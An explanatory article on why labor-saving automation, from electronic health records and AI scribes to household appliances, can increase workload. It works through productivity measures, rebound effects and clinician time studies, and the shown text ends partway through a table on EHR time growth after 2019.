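# Why automation sometimes increases workload, and what that implies for forecasts of AI's economic impact

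## What workload, productivity and labor substitution measure

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It normally shortens the automated task, but sometimes the people who work with the new tool end up with more to do than they had without it. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth and jobs can go wrong if they count the time saved on the task but not the added work.

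Medical records are the best-measured case. An electronic health record (EHR) is software in which clinicians read and write patient notes, orders, results and messages. The US government promoted EHRs partly as a way to save time. Its web page *Medical Practice Efficiencies & Cost Savings* states, as it did in 2012, that EHRs "can reduce the amount of time providers spend doing paperwork". In 2009 Congress passed a law that provided some $20 billion in subsidies for adoption. By then, studies comparing doctors' work on paper and on computers had more often found that documentation took longer on the computer. *Measuring Documentation Burden in Healthcare* (Wang, West and colleagues, 2024), a review for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, links the growing documentation burden to the 2009 law and the wide adoption of EHRs. American physicians now spend an average of 2.3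 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care.

Whether the software failed depends on what one measures. RAND's *Health Information Technology* projected savings of more than $77 billion a year, some of them from nurses' administrative time, and defined an efficiency saving as the same work done with fewer resources. But a hospital's work may not stay the same. If doctors see more patients, write longer notes or take over typing that a clerk used to do, their hours can rise even when the software saves time in every way projected.

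### The clinical software

"Electronic health record" is a loose term for several programs, which hospitals bought at different times. In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, a study of hospital costs, Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012) point out that nearly all the information in these systems was already in billing offices, medical records departments and doctors' offices. The software automates its collection, which can change who enters the information and when. By their count, 75 to 85 percent of US hospitals had older components, such as a central database of patient information, by 2009, but fewer than a quarter had software that let physicians enter their own orders.

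That last component is order entry, often called CPOE (computerized provider order entry), which is software in which clinicians type their own orders for drugs and tests. A handwritten drug order passes through four steps: a doctor writes it, someone at the pharmacy reads the handwriting, a pharmacist checks and releases the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. Order entry makes the second step largely unnecessary because the order arrives legible and complete, but the doctor has to fill in a screen. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from a federal patient safety site, lists "more or new work for clinicians" first among the unintended consequences.

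Decision support is software that warns, recommends or ranks while a clinician is making a decision. The US government's *Glossary of Selected Terms Related to Health IT* gives as examples a drug-interaction alert while the doctor is prescribing and a guideline-based reminder during the care of a chronic disease. Hospitals generally run it with order entry.

The newest of these tools, the AI scribe, records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, so the clinician proofreads the note instead of typing it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, for example, requires health services to ensure that users review and approve the scribe's output before anyone acts on it.

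### Workload, productivity and substitution

Workload is the hours and effort a job requires from the people doing it, including checking, correcting and after-hours work. For clinicians, it includes documentation time, the time they spend writing and editing the record of care.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The official US definition of hours worked, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, covers employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers. It counts coffee breaks and machine downtime but excludes paid vacations. It also covers the time a doctor spends finishing notes at ten at night, but the statistics include that time only if somebody reports it.

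Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined. Statisticians calculate its growth as a remainder, following a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1957:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labor's share × growth in labor)

Each input's share is its fraction of the value of output, and the shares sum to one, assuming that markets are competitive and that doubling every input doubles output. Rearranging the equation shows that growth in labor productivity is roughly TFP growth, plus capital's share times the growth in capital per hour, plus a term for a more skilled workforce. A firm can therefore raise output per hour just by buying more equipment.

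The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob digs the same distance with two people and an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees. Bob's labor productivity is five times Alice's, but their total factor productivity (TFP) is equal because their combined inputs cost the same. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator, but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50 percent higher than Bob's, perhaps because he schedules better or has more skilled operators.

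Labor substitution is the fall in human labor used for a given set of tasks when machines do some of the work. Moving from Alice's method to Bob's replaces eight workers in ten. Because the set of tasks is held fixed, substitution can be high even if total employment doesn't fall. A mile of trench takes ten worker-days at Alice's rate and one and a third at Carlos's, so substitution on each mile is 87 percent. But if cheaper trenches led customers to order seven and a half times as many miles, the trade would employ as many diggers as before.

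Hospitals also make these effects harder to find in national figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes government and nonprofit institutions serving households, including nonprofit hospitals, from its headline business-sector productivity measure. National accountants estimate the output of these institutions mainly from staff pay, so their measured productivity will grow little or not at all, regardless of how software affects the work.

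### The hours identity

A single identity keeps these quantities apart:

**hours = number of units done × minutes per unit + fixed overhead**

The minutes are converted to hours. A unit might be a clinical note, an insurance claim or a piece of code. Fixed overhead is time that does not vary with the number of units, such as training, software updates and meetings about the software.

Suppose a team handles 100 cases a month at 60 minutes each, with no overhead. A new tool cuts the time per case to 36 minutes, a gross time saving of 40 percent. Prompting the tool and checking and correcting its output add nine minutes, or 15 percent of the original hour. A case now takes 45 minutes, so the net time saving is 25 percent. The team's total hours depend on how many cases come in.

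| | Cases | Minutes per case | Hours | Change in hours | Cases per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 60 | 100 | – | 1.00 |
| Same volume | 100 | 45 | 75 | −25% | 1.33 |
| Volume up 20% | 120 | 45 | 90 | −10% | 1.33 |
| Volume up 50% | 150 | 45 | 112.5 | +12.5% | 1.33 |

Output per hour rises by a third in every row after the first, including the one in which people work longer. Hours increase when volume rises by more than one third (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). A forecaster who used the gross saving, which leaves out the nine minutes of checking, would put that threshold at two thirds. For the bottom row, the forecaster would predict a 10 percent fall in hours (0.60 × 1.5 = 0.90), but the team works 12.5 percent more.

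The four measures also diverge in the bottom row. Workload in hours is up by an eighth, and labor productivity is up by a third. Substitution is 25 percent, since the original 100 cases now need 75 hours of human work, down from 100. TFP depends on the price of the tool. If the software costs as much per 100 cases as the 25 hours of labor it replaces, TFP is unchanged, as with Bob's excavator.

Added overhead can cancel the remaining time savings. For example, the same team might spend 20 hours a month on overhead before the tool arrives and 30 afterwards, with the extra ten going to training and monitoring the software. If volume rises 20 percent, the team works 120 hours a month both before (100 + 20) and after (90 + 30), but completes a fifth more cases.

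### The task, the worker's day and the occupation

The amount of work can increase in a task, in a person's working day or across a whole occupation, and evidence about one of these does not show whether work increased in the others.

Time spent on a single task is measured in minutes per unit. A working day includes all of a person's tasks, so a saving on one may shrink or disappear in the total. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, across five US academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes, or about 10 percent. Total time in the electronic health record (EHR) fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3 percent, because documentation is a minority of the work clinicians do there. Work outside scheduled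 hours showed no statistically significant change, and clinicians with scribes saw about half a visit more per week.

Even these figures do not measure how long anyone works in a week. They are rates per eight scheduled hours, and the main estimates of time hold the number of visits constant (the results were similar without that adjustment). In the identity, they correspond roughly to minutes per unit. So a doctor who takes on an extra half-day clinic can work a longer week even as all of these rates improve.

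An occupation's workload is the total hours worked by everyone in it. By this measure, record software can substitute for labor in one occupation and add to the workload of another. The savings the government lists for medical practices include transcription and the pulling and refiling of paper charts, which is largely clerical work. RAND's researchers also counted on reductions in clerical staff. The physician Jaan Sidorov objected to their assumptions in 2006, and Dranove and colleagues add that the projection seems to rest on the software replacing a doctor's entire clerical staff.

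A hypothetical clinic has ten doctors and five transcriptionists, who each work 40 hours a week. New software lets the clinic go from five transcriptionists to one, but each doctor now works two extra hours a week typing. The doctors' total rises from 400 hours a week to 420, while transcription falls from 200 to 40, so the clinic's total falls from 600 to 460. The doctors can correctly say that the software gave them more work, and an economist can correctly report that the clinic's labor fell by 23 percent.

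For the same reason, more work in one occupation does not mean more employment in the economy. The extra hours may have moved from another occupation, as in the clinic, or existing staff may work them in the evening, without employers hiring anyone. If employers do hire, some recruits will leave other jobs, and the patients, insurers or taxpayers who pay them will have less to spend elsewhere. Total employment depends on how many people want work and on spending across the whole economy, so it cannot be inferred from doctors' hours. Four lost transcription jobs also do not show that national employment has fallen by four, since the people who held them may find other work.

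### How researchers measure the time

In a time-and-motion study, an observer follows a worker and records each task and how long it takes. The record includes conversations, phone calls and waiting, whether or not they involve a computer, but each day of work studied takes a day of an observer's time. Wang and colleagues found 135 articles on measuring documentation burden and reported that such direct tracking was fairly uncommon.

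Most researchers rely instead on software activity logs, the time-stamped traces that clinicians leave as they use the record. Logs cover thousands of people cheaply and without relying on anyone's memory, but researchers need a rule for what counts as activity. One rule requires at least three mouse clicks, 15 keystrokes or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement in a minute, so it may miss time a doctor spends sitting still and reading a long history. Definitions of after-hours work also differ. One research group counted from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. on clinic days, plus any time on unscheduled days; another measured "pajama time" from 5 p.m. to 7 a.m. Only the second measure includes work between 5 and 7 p.m. on a clinic day, so it is risky to compare totals across studies.

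Both methods measure time, but workload also includes effort. Wang and colleagues use time as a proxy for burden, and judged that only about a tenth of the studies clearly linked what they measured to burden. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the scribe study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the minutes saved are unlikely to account fully for the changes in clinicians' burnout. A job can become less tiring without becoming much shorter, and presumably the reverse happens too.

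A randomized trial tests whether the tool caused the change. Researchers assign the tool by chance, so that people with and without it are alike on average, and then compare the two groups using observers, logs or questionnaires. The scribe study was not randomized. At four of the five institutions, eligible physicians chose whether to adopt, and those who volunteer for a scribe may differ from those who do not. To address this, Rotenstein and colleagues compared how each group changed over time, which removes fixed differences between the groups but not a difference that emerges just as the tool arrives. Randomization handles that problem, but it helps less with questions about volume. A trial that gives scribes to half of a clinic's doctors for two months can measure minutes per note and evening work, but the clinic may not decide how many more patients to book until every doctor has one.

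## Theory: how a labor-saving tool can add work

A tool that cuts one person's minutes per unit can add minutes for someone else. It can also raise the number of units or the fixed overhead in the hours identity. At least seven mechanisms can have one of these effects, each under conditions that only some workplaces meet.

### Work moves from the clerk to the skilled user

A manager who wanted a letter in 1970 dictated it, and a typist typed it. Word processors made typing and correcting easy enough for the manager to do, which gave the employer a reason to do without the typist. The total time spent on letters fell, but the time the manager spent on them rose.

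In 1985, during this change, the economist Peter Sassone began a series of twenty case studies in departments of five large US corporations, as Newport recounts in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*. The results, published in 1992, linked low office productivity to a shortage of support staff, which left managers and professionals doing clerical work.

Whether such a shift wastes money depends on relative wages. In the earlier clinic example, doctors typed for 20 extra hours a week, which replaced 160 hours of transcription. The clinic saves money unless an hour of a doctor's time costs more than eight hours of a transcriptionist's. But this assumes the doctors are willing to work the extra hours. If they aren't, the 20 hours come out of their time with patients, and at three visits an hour, the clinic loses 60 visits a week.

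Something similar happened in American homes, according to the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who wrote *More Work for Mother* (1983). *Less Work For Mother?*, in Invention & Technology, sets out the argument. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of household servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households grew by a fifth. Wives took over cleaning that maids had done, using a vacuum cleaner instead of a broom. The vacuum cleaner did not necessarily cause this change, since immigration restrictions soon made servants even scarcer. The link is more direct with the car. As more housewives learned to drive, shops stopped delivering, and by 1974 women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in stores, up from less than two hours in the 1920s.

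A tool does not shift work in this way if it removes the clerk's step completely. Electronic toll collection, for instance, replaces the toll collector without giving the driver anything to do. The shift also adds little work when delegating a task takes as long as doing it, as with a two-line email.

### Someone has to check and correct the output

When software produces a draft, a recommendation or a piece of code, the person responsible for it usually has to look it over. The net time saving per unit is then:

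**time without the tool − (prompting + checking + error rate × time to correct an error)**

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. With the tool, prompting takes five minutes and checking takes 15. One draft in five has a serious error that takes 50 minutes to fix, which adds ten minutes on average. The total is 30 minutes, so the tool saves half the time. On an unfamiliar subject, checking might take 40 minutes and half the drafts might need fixing. The total is then 70 minutes, ten more than writing the report by hand.

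A more accurate tool reduces the time spent correcting drafts, but not necessarily the time spent checking them. If only one draft in a hundred has a serious error, corrections may average just 30 seconds per draft, but the writer still has to read all hundred to find the bad one. In *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, Hua (2026) calls this a "verification bottleneck", where evaluating text replaces producing it as the main limit on office work. Hua is arguing about where office work is heading and does not measure how long checking takes.

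Checking a tool can take more effort than it is worth, even when the tool performs well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a system performed worse when a computer helped the operator. The operator still made the decisions, so checking the computer was extra work.

Checking adds little work when it is quick or unnecessary. A programmer can run a set of automatic tests in seconds, and film recommendations don't need proofreading. An employer can also decide to check only one draft in ten, which cuts checking time by 90 percent but misses about nine errors in ten.

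### The remaining tasks are the hard ones

Bainbridge wrote mainly about control rooms in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operator. The operator's job was then to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some plants made operators write readings in a log to keep them alert, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone then has to notice when an alarm is broken. And if the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for choosing which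 of the computer's decisions to reject.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and has to make repeated corrections, which adds to the workload during an emergency. An operator who has not been controlling the plant also lacks recent knowledge of its state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no such time. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

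The same logic applies to work that arrives as a series of cases. Suppose a specialist sees 15 easy cases at four minutes each and five hard ones at 20 minutes each, for a total of 160 minutes. Software takes over the easy cases, and the employer fills the freed hour with three more hard ones. The specialist still works 160 minutes, but the work probably takes more effort because there are now eight hard cases with no easy ones in between.

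These problems mostly disappear if the system can stop safely and cheaply when something goes wrong, because nobody then has to take over in a hurry. Frequent faults also help, since they keep the operator in practice. People who are already overloaded may gain more from automation than they lose. In a study Bainbridge cites, people did better with manual control when managing a single process, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Her evidence comes from plants and cockpits of the 1970s and early 1980s, so applying it to office or clinical work means reasoning by analogy, although the limits on attention and memory are general.

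### Lower cost raises demand

When a task becomes cheaper or faster, people often want more of it. This extra demand, called rebound, offsets part or all of the time saved. The size of the rebound depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

Suppose that labor is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition keeps the price in proportion to *t*, the net time per unit. If quantity varies as *t* to the power −ε, then:

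**hours = quantity × time per unit ∝ t^(−ε) × t = t^(1−ε)**

When *t* falls, hours fall if ε is less than 1 (the exponent is positive) and rise if ε is greater than 1 (the exponent is negative). The table shows what happens when the tool halves *t*.

| Elasticity (ε) | Quantity | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1.00 | × 0.50 | −50% |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | −29% |
| 1 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 | none |
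| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | +41% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, rebound cancels about two fifths of the expected saving. At 1.5, it exceeds the saving, so total work increases.

In most markets the threshold is higher than 1, because the price falls by less than the labor time does. If wages make up half the price, halving the labor time lowers the price by only 25 percent. Quantity still has to double to keep hours constant, which takes an elasticity of 2.4. Insured patients may not notice a lower price. But a clinic with a waiting list can fill its newly open appointments without changing its price, so its doctors' hours may not fall until the list is gone.

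Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same condition from output per worker and applies it to three American industries. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Later, output per hour grew faster than consumption, and the number of production workers making broadwoven fabric in the US fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of the loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

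| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Automobiles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen describes these estimates as very rough, but the decline is large in every case. It happens because people value some uses of a product more than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even at a high price, while curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. As the price falls, buyers add one use after another, until they have cloth for most of the things they want it for. A further price cut then has little effect on how much they buy.

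One of the demand curves in Bessen's paper can be used to calculate when labor-saving inventions stop adding work and start removing it. If the values people place on a product follow an exponential distribution, the elasticity of demand is proportional to the price. Suppose the elasticity starts at 2, and three successive inventions each halve the price and the time needed to make a unit. Total hours worked go from 100 to 136, then to 112, then to 72. The first invention adds work and the next two remove it, even though the demand curve stays the same. A forecaster who had seen only the first would wrongly expect the next two to add work as well.

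The condition also assumes that people still do part of the work. If machines do all of it, higher demand doesn't create any hours of work for people. Bessen found that full automation of an occupation was rare in the past. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But he limited his analysis of AI to the following ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations completely.

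### Standards rise to absorb the saving

People can also use the time they save to do the job better. A doctor who can produce a note in half the time may write a longer one, and a household with a washing machine may wash clothes more often.

Housework is the classic case. Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) found that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as women had 50 years earlier. Cowan attributed this partly to wives taking over the work of servants and laundries, and partly to higher standards. Families began to change their underwear daily instead of weekly and to vacuum rugs every week instead of beating them twice a year. By the 1980s, according to Invention & Technology, the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

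The machines did save time on each load. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a 1945–46 government study of farm wives that reported on one woman in detail. Without electricity, she needed about eight and a half hours to wash and iron a 38-pound load. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, and a supply of hot water, she needed less than two and a half. If weekly hours did not fall despite savings this large, the amount of laundry must have grown about as fast as the time per pound shrank, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.

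Other researchers dispute that hours stayed the same. Greenwood and colleagues use estimates by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott, in which the average household's cooking, laundry and cleaning fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975. In their model, cheaper appliances alone account for 28 percentage points of a 51-point rise in women's labor force participation. *Housework now takes much less time* (Gershuny and Harms, 2016) re-examines the diaries that homemakers kept for the Department of Agriculture between 1924 and 1932. Vanek had worked from published tables of these diaries. Gershuny and Harms had many of the originals, and they reject the claim that housework time had not declined.

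The economist Valerie Ramey's 2009 figures fall between Lebergott's steep decline and the idea that women's housework hours did not change. She estimates that prime-age women's housework fell by about six hours a week from 1900 to 1965 and by another 12 hours by 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours from 1900 to 2005, and the average for the whole population increased slightly.

Researchers disagree partly because they count different women. Vanek's result applies only to women without paid jobs. Invention & Technology puts housework at 50 to 60 hours a week for full-time housewives and 35 for those with full-time jobs. The share of married women in the labor force rose from about 25 percent in 1950 to 50 percent in 1980. If housewives had done 55 hours and employed wives 35 throughout, the average for all wives would still have fallen from 50 hours to 45. This can't explain a drop from 58 to 18,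 but it shows how women's average hours could fall even if housewives' hours did not.

Higher standards probably absorbed much of the time saved for several decades, but not all of it permanently. Standards stop absorbing time when a fixed rule sets them, as with a form that has ten boxes, or when further improvement is hardly noticeable. It also matters who sets them. A family that chooses cleaner clothes has decided that they are worth the time, whereas a doctor whose employer starts to require longer notes has to spend extra time because of someone else's decision.

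### Both sides of a contest automate

Contest automation is automation by opposing parties, such as hospitals and insurers in a billing dispute, in which each side's output becomes the other's work. Job applications have the same structure. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications for one position, and each takes an hour to write and five minutes to read. The applicants spend 100 hours and the employer about eight. If AI then cuts the writing time to ten minutes and five times as many applications arrive, the applicants spend 83 hours and the employer 42. The total rises from 108 hours to 125 for the same single position, even though the tool saves 50 minutes on each application.

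This differs from ordinary rebound because the extra units largely cancel each other out. Someone who buys more cloth still has more cloth if everyone else does the same, but an applicant who sends more applications gains nothing if every rival does too. An applicant who stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. The employer may respond by buying screening software, and applicants may adjust their applications to get past it.

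A fee or a limit on the number of applications can prevent the increase. So can full automation on both sides, which would leave little human work even if the volume were enormous. Some contests also have useful results, such as a better match between worker and job or payment of a claim that an insurer wrongly refused.

### Learning and redesign take time

To be worthwhile, a new tool needs complementary investment in training, redesigned work and new organization. The hours this takes are overhead in the hours identity, and they come before most of the savings. If each worker spends 50 hours learning a tool and changing routines around it, and the tool then saves an hour a week, the employer breaks even after almost a year. The same delay can appear in national statistics as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls or dips before it rises.

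The extra work is temporary only if the tool and the staff stay in place long enough. If a new version arrives every six months and workers have to start again, each worker spends 50 hours on every version and saves 26. Rapid improvement in the software can therefore prolong the transition, unless newer versions are easier to learn or much of what workers know carries over.

### How long the added work lasts and who benefits

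| Mechanism | What increases | How long it lasts | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work moves to the skilled user | That user's minutes per unit | Until the employer changes the staffing | The employer, if the clerical wages saved exceed the value of the skilled time |
| Checking and correcting | Minutes per unit | Correcting shrinks as tools improve; checking lasts as long as a person must answer for the output | Anyone whom an error would have harmed |
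| Hard cases and monitoring | Effort, training and minutes per remaining case | As long as automation is partial | People who depend on the system when it fails |
| Higher demand | Number of units | Until the market saturates | Buyers |
| Higher standards | Number of units or minutes per unit | Often permanently | Whoever receives the better product, if they value it |
| Contest automation | The other side's units | As long as submissions are cheap and people handle them | One side at the other's expense, with little gain overall |
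| Learning and redesign | Overhead | Temporarily, unless the tool keeps changing | Later users |

Extra hours worked to meet higher demand produce extra output, but hours spent checking or competing produce little that a customer would pay for. Higher standards are harder to classify, because a cleaner house or a more complete medical record may be a real gain that isn't counted in any statistic.

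### Displacement, new tasks and so-so automation

*Automation and New Tasks*, a 2019 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, presents a model that connects changes in individual tasks to the demand for labor. In this model, production consists of many tasks, each done by either labor or capital, and technology affects workers in three ways. The displacement effect occurs when capital takes over tasks that people did, which reduces labor's share of income. The productivity effect occurs when production becomes cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, and it always raises the demand for labor.

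Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to US industries and attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Automation hurts workers most when it displaces them but saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". Suppose a firm spends $60 of every $100 in costs on wages, and a machine takes over tasks that cost $6 in wages. Payroll falls by 10 percent, and output would have to rise by 11 percent to restore it. If the machine costs $1, total costs fall by 5 percent, and an elasticity of demand of about 2 would restore payroll. If it costs $5.70, total costs fall by only 0.3 percent, and the elasticity would have to be about 35. The firm would still buy the $5.70 machine because it saves 30 cents. But the firm's customers would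 have almost nothing extra to spend elsewhere, so other employers would gain little business.

Added work can make an impressive tool so-so. Suppose the $1 machine also requires the remaining staff to spend $4.70 worth of time checking its output. If the firm pays for that time, its costs fall by only 0.3 percent and its payroll by about 2 percent, so the machine saves little money and displaces few people. But if salaried staff do the checking in the evening for no extra pay, recorded costs fall by 5 percent and payroll by 10 percent. The tool then looks like a success, though most of the saving is the employees' unpaid time.

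## Observation: electronic health records and clinicians' time

Hospitals and clinics gave up paper charts at different times, so for about two decades researchers could time clinicians doing the same work on paper and on a computer. Those comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether EHRs added to clinicians' work. Later studies cover far more people, but most don't include a comparison group using paper charts.

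### Paper compared with computers

By early 2004, researchers had published 23 usable studies that timed nurses or physicians documenting care on paper and on computers. Only five were randomized trials, and twelve compared one group before and after installation. In the studies from 1990 onward, averaged by sample size, nurses spent 24.5 percent less time documenting during a shift with bedside computers and 23.5 percent less with desktops at a central station. Physicians took 17.5 percent longer with bedside systems and 8.2 percent longer with central desktops. These averages exclude systems built for order entry, which added far more to physicians' time.

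Computers saved nurses documentation time only in studies of whole shifts. When researchers timed the charting for a single patient, nurses took 8 to 128 percent longer on a computer. One randomized trial that measured both may explain the difference. The computer lengthened the documentation for admitting a patient from 16.8 to 18.1 minutes but cut routine charting from 20.5 to 14.4 percent of the shift. Nurses admit each patient once but chart throughout the shift, so the saving in routine charting matters more.

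Physicians probably gained less than nurses because they compose free text and look things up while writing, so a more complete record also gives them more to read. Nurses mostly fill in standard forms, and some of the bedside systems copied readings from monitors automatically. Nurses also tend to work in one place and use one system all day, whereas many physicians move between sites.

Later studies found smaller time savings and larger time increases than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the extra time came only from unfamiliarity. In studies done within three months of installation, documentation took 34 percent less time per shift and about 6 percent more per patient. In later studies, it took only 10 percent less per shift and 66 percent more per patient. Perhaps the support staff who help with a launch had left by then, or clinicians had begun to use more of the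 software's functions. The evidence is weak, because the early and late studies took place in different institutions. The 66 percent figure also depends heavily on one large study of home care nurses, who took more than twice as long with a handheld device as on paper.

Following the same doctors for several years is a better test. *The effect of electronic health records adoption on patient visit volume at an academic ophthalmology department* reports on eight eye doctors who saw an average of 14.9 patients per half-day session in 2008, before the EHR, and 12.0 the year after. In 2012 the six who still held clinics there saw 18.5 percent fewer patients than in 2008. Support staff per session also fell at first, from 2.8 to 2.6, which may explain a little of the drop. In this department the added work appeared as fewer patients per session, which is easy to miss if a study measures only hours.

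The best-known study that found no increase in physicians' time per patient was done at five primary care clinics in Boston. In *Primary care physician time utilization before and after implementation of an electronic health record*, Pizziferri, Kittler, Volk and colleagues (2005) observed 20 physicians before the clinics adopted electronic records and 20 after, with 16 physicians in both groups. Physicians spent 27.55 minutes per patient during clinic sessions before the change and 27.05 after. Computer work rose from about one minute per patient to five, while paperwork fell from 7.6 minutes to 3.7 and phone time fell by most of a minute.

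Two things weaken the conclusion that the EHR took no extra time from these doctors. With so few doctors, the margin of error runs from five more minutes per patient to six fewer. The observers also timed only clinic sessions. In a survey, the physicians estimated that documenting a visit by an established patient took 9.9 minutes with the EHR, compared with 6.9 on paper. Fifteen of the 23 who answered finished notes outside the session, on average for two thirds of their patients. Such estimates can be wrong, but for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, three extra minutes per patient would add up to an hour, and an observer in the clinic would miss any of that work done at home.

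The evidence from general practice is similarly mixed. *The impact of eHealth use on general practice workload in the pre-COVID-19 era*, a systematic review, classifies 62 percent of the reported effects of EHRs as increases in workload, 26 percent as reductions and 11 percent as no change. This count weights trivial and large effects equally, but it does show that savings are possible. In one of the studies, doctors reported saving 44 minutes a day after five months with the software.

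Some British hospitals still used paper in 2024, which allowed a more recent comparison. In *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* (Arab, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2025), medical students timed the work of 137 resident doctors (doctors in postgraduate training) for four hours each. Doctors with electronic records spent 44.1 percent of the time on administrative tasks such as writing notes and chasing test results, compared with 37.3 percent for those with paper. The gap is about 16 minutes in four hours, or 18 percent more administrative time, which is close to the older figure for physicians with bedside systems. But the researchers did not adjust for differences between the groups. A larger share of the doctors with electronic records were women, and in the study as a whole women spent more time than men on work away from patients.

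### The working day

There is better evidence for how much of a doctor's day electronic health records (EHRs) take up than for how much time they added. Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues (2016), in *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, observed 57 US physicians in four specialties for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27 percent of the office day with patients and 49.2 percent on the EHR and desk work. The 21 who also kept after-hours diaries reported working another one to two hours a night.

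Activity logs show a similar pattern for many more people. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) used logs from November 2021 to April 2022 for 200,081 US physicians whose organizations run software from Epic, the largest American vendor. Time stops counting as active after five seconds without a click or keystroke. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, physicians were active in the EHR for 5.8 hours. They spent 2.3 of those hours on documentation, as mentioned earlier, 1.1 on reading charts, and about 0.8 each on orders, the inbox and everything else.

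About 3.4 of the 5.8 hours fell during the eight hours of clinic time, taking up roughly two fifths of it. Another 1.2 came before or after clinic on days with appointments, and 1.3 came on days without any. Some of the work on days without appointments may have been done during paid time set aside for it, which the scheduling data do not show. Estimates of the after-hours share vary with its definition. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours Among Primary Care Pediatricians* lists earlier estimates from 12 to 30 percent and reports 15 percent based on doctors' actual schedules.

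An observational study in the Veterans Health Administration, the US public health system for former soldiers, produced an estimate close to those from the logs. For *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration*, Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) watched 23 clinicians over shared screens. The clinicians used the EHR for 35 percent of the average in-person visit, 46 percent of the average phone visit, and another 54 minutes between visits in each four-hour session. Averaged over the 211 visits, the total is roughly 100 minutes per session, or a little over 40 percent (the paper's own summary gives a figure of more than two hours). The pattern is similar in emergency departments, which don't schedule appointments. Doctors there spend over a third of a shift at the computer and an estimated one to two hours more afterwards, according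 to *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*.

Time in the EHR varies widely by specialty, even among physicians who use the same vendor's software. In the national logs, infectious disease specialists spent 8.4 hours in the EHR for every eight hours scheduled with patients. Primary care physicians were also near the top, at 7.3 hours, while orthopedists spent 3.3 and anesthesiologists 2.5. A surgeon who fixes a broken wrist has less to read and explain than a doctor trying to diagnose a persistent fever.

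### Growth after 2019

Physicians' time in the electronic health record (EHR) kept rising long after installation. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2024), in *More Tethered to the EHR*, followed 141 primary care physicians at the University of Wisconsin from the year before the COVID-19 pandemic to the year ending in March 2023. EHR time per eight scheduled hours rose by 28.4 minutes, or 7.8 percent. The paper's supplement shows that weekly EHR time for a physician working full time in clinic rose from 20.5 hours to 21.8.

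Hardly any of the increase came from writing notes. Robeznieks, in *Why academic physicians are still "tethered" to the EHR*, gives the breakdown:

| Activity | Added minutes per 8 scheduled hours | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 23.1 | +58.9% |
| Inbox | 14.0 | +24.4% |
| Reading charts | 7.2 | +13.0% |
| Notes | 2.9 | +2.3% |

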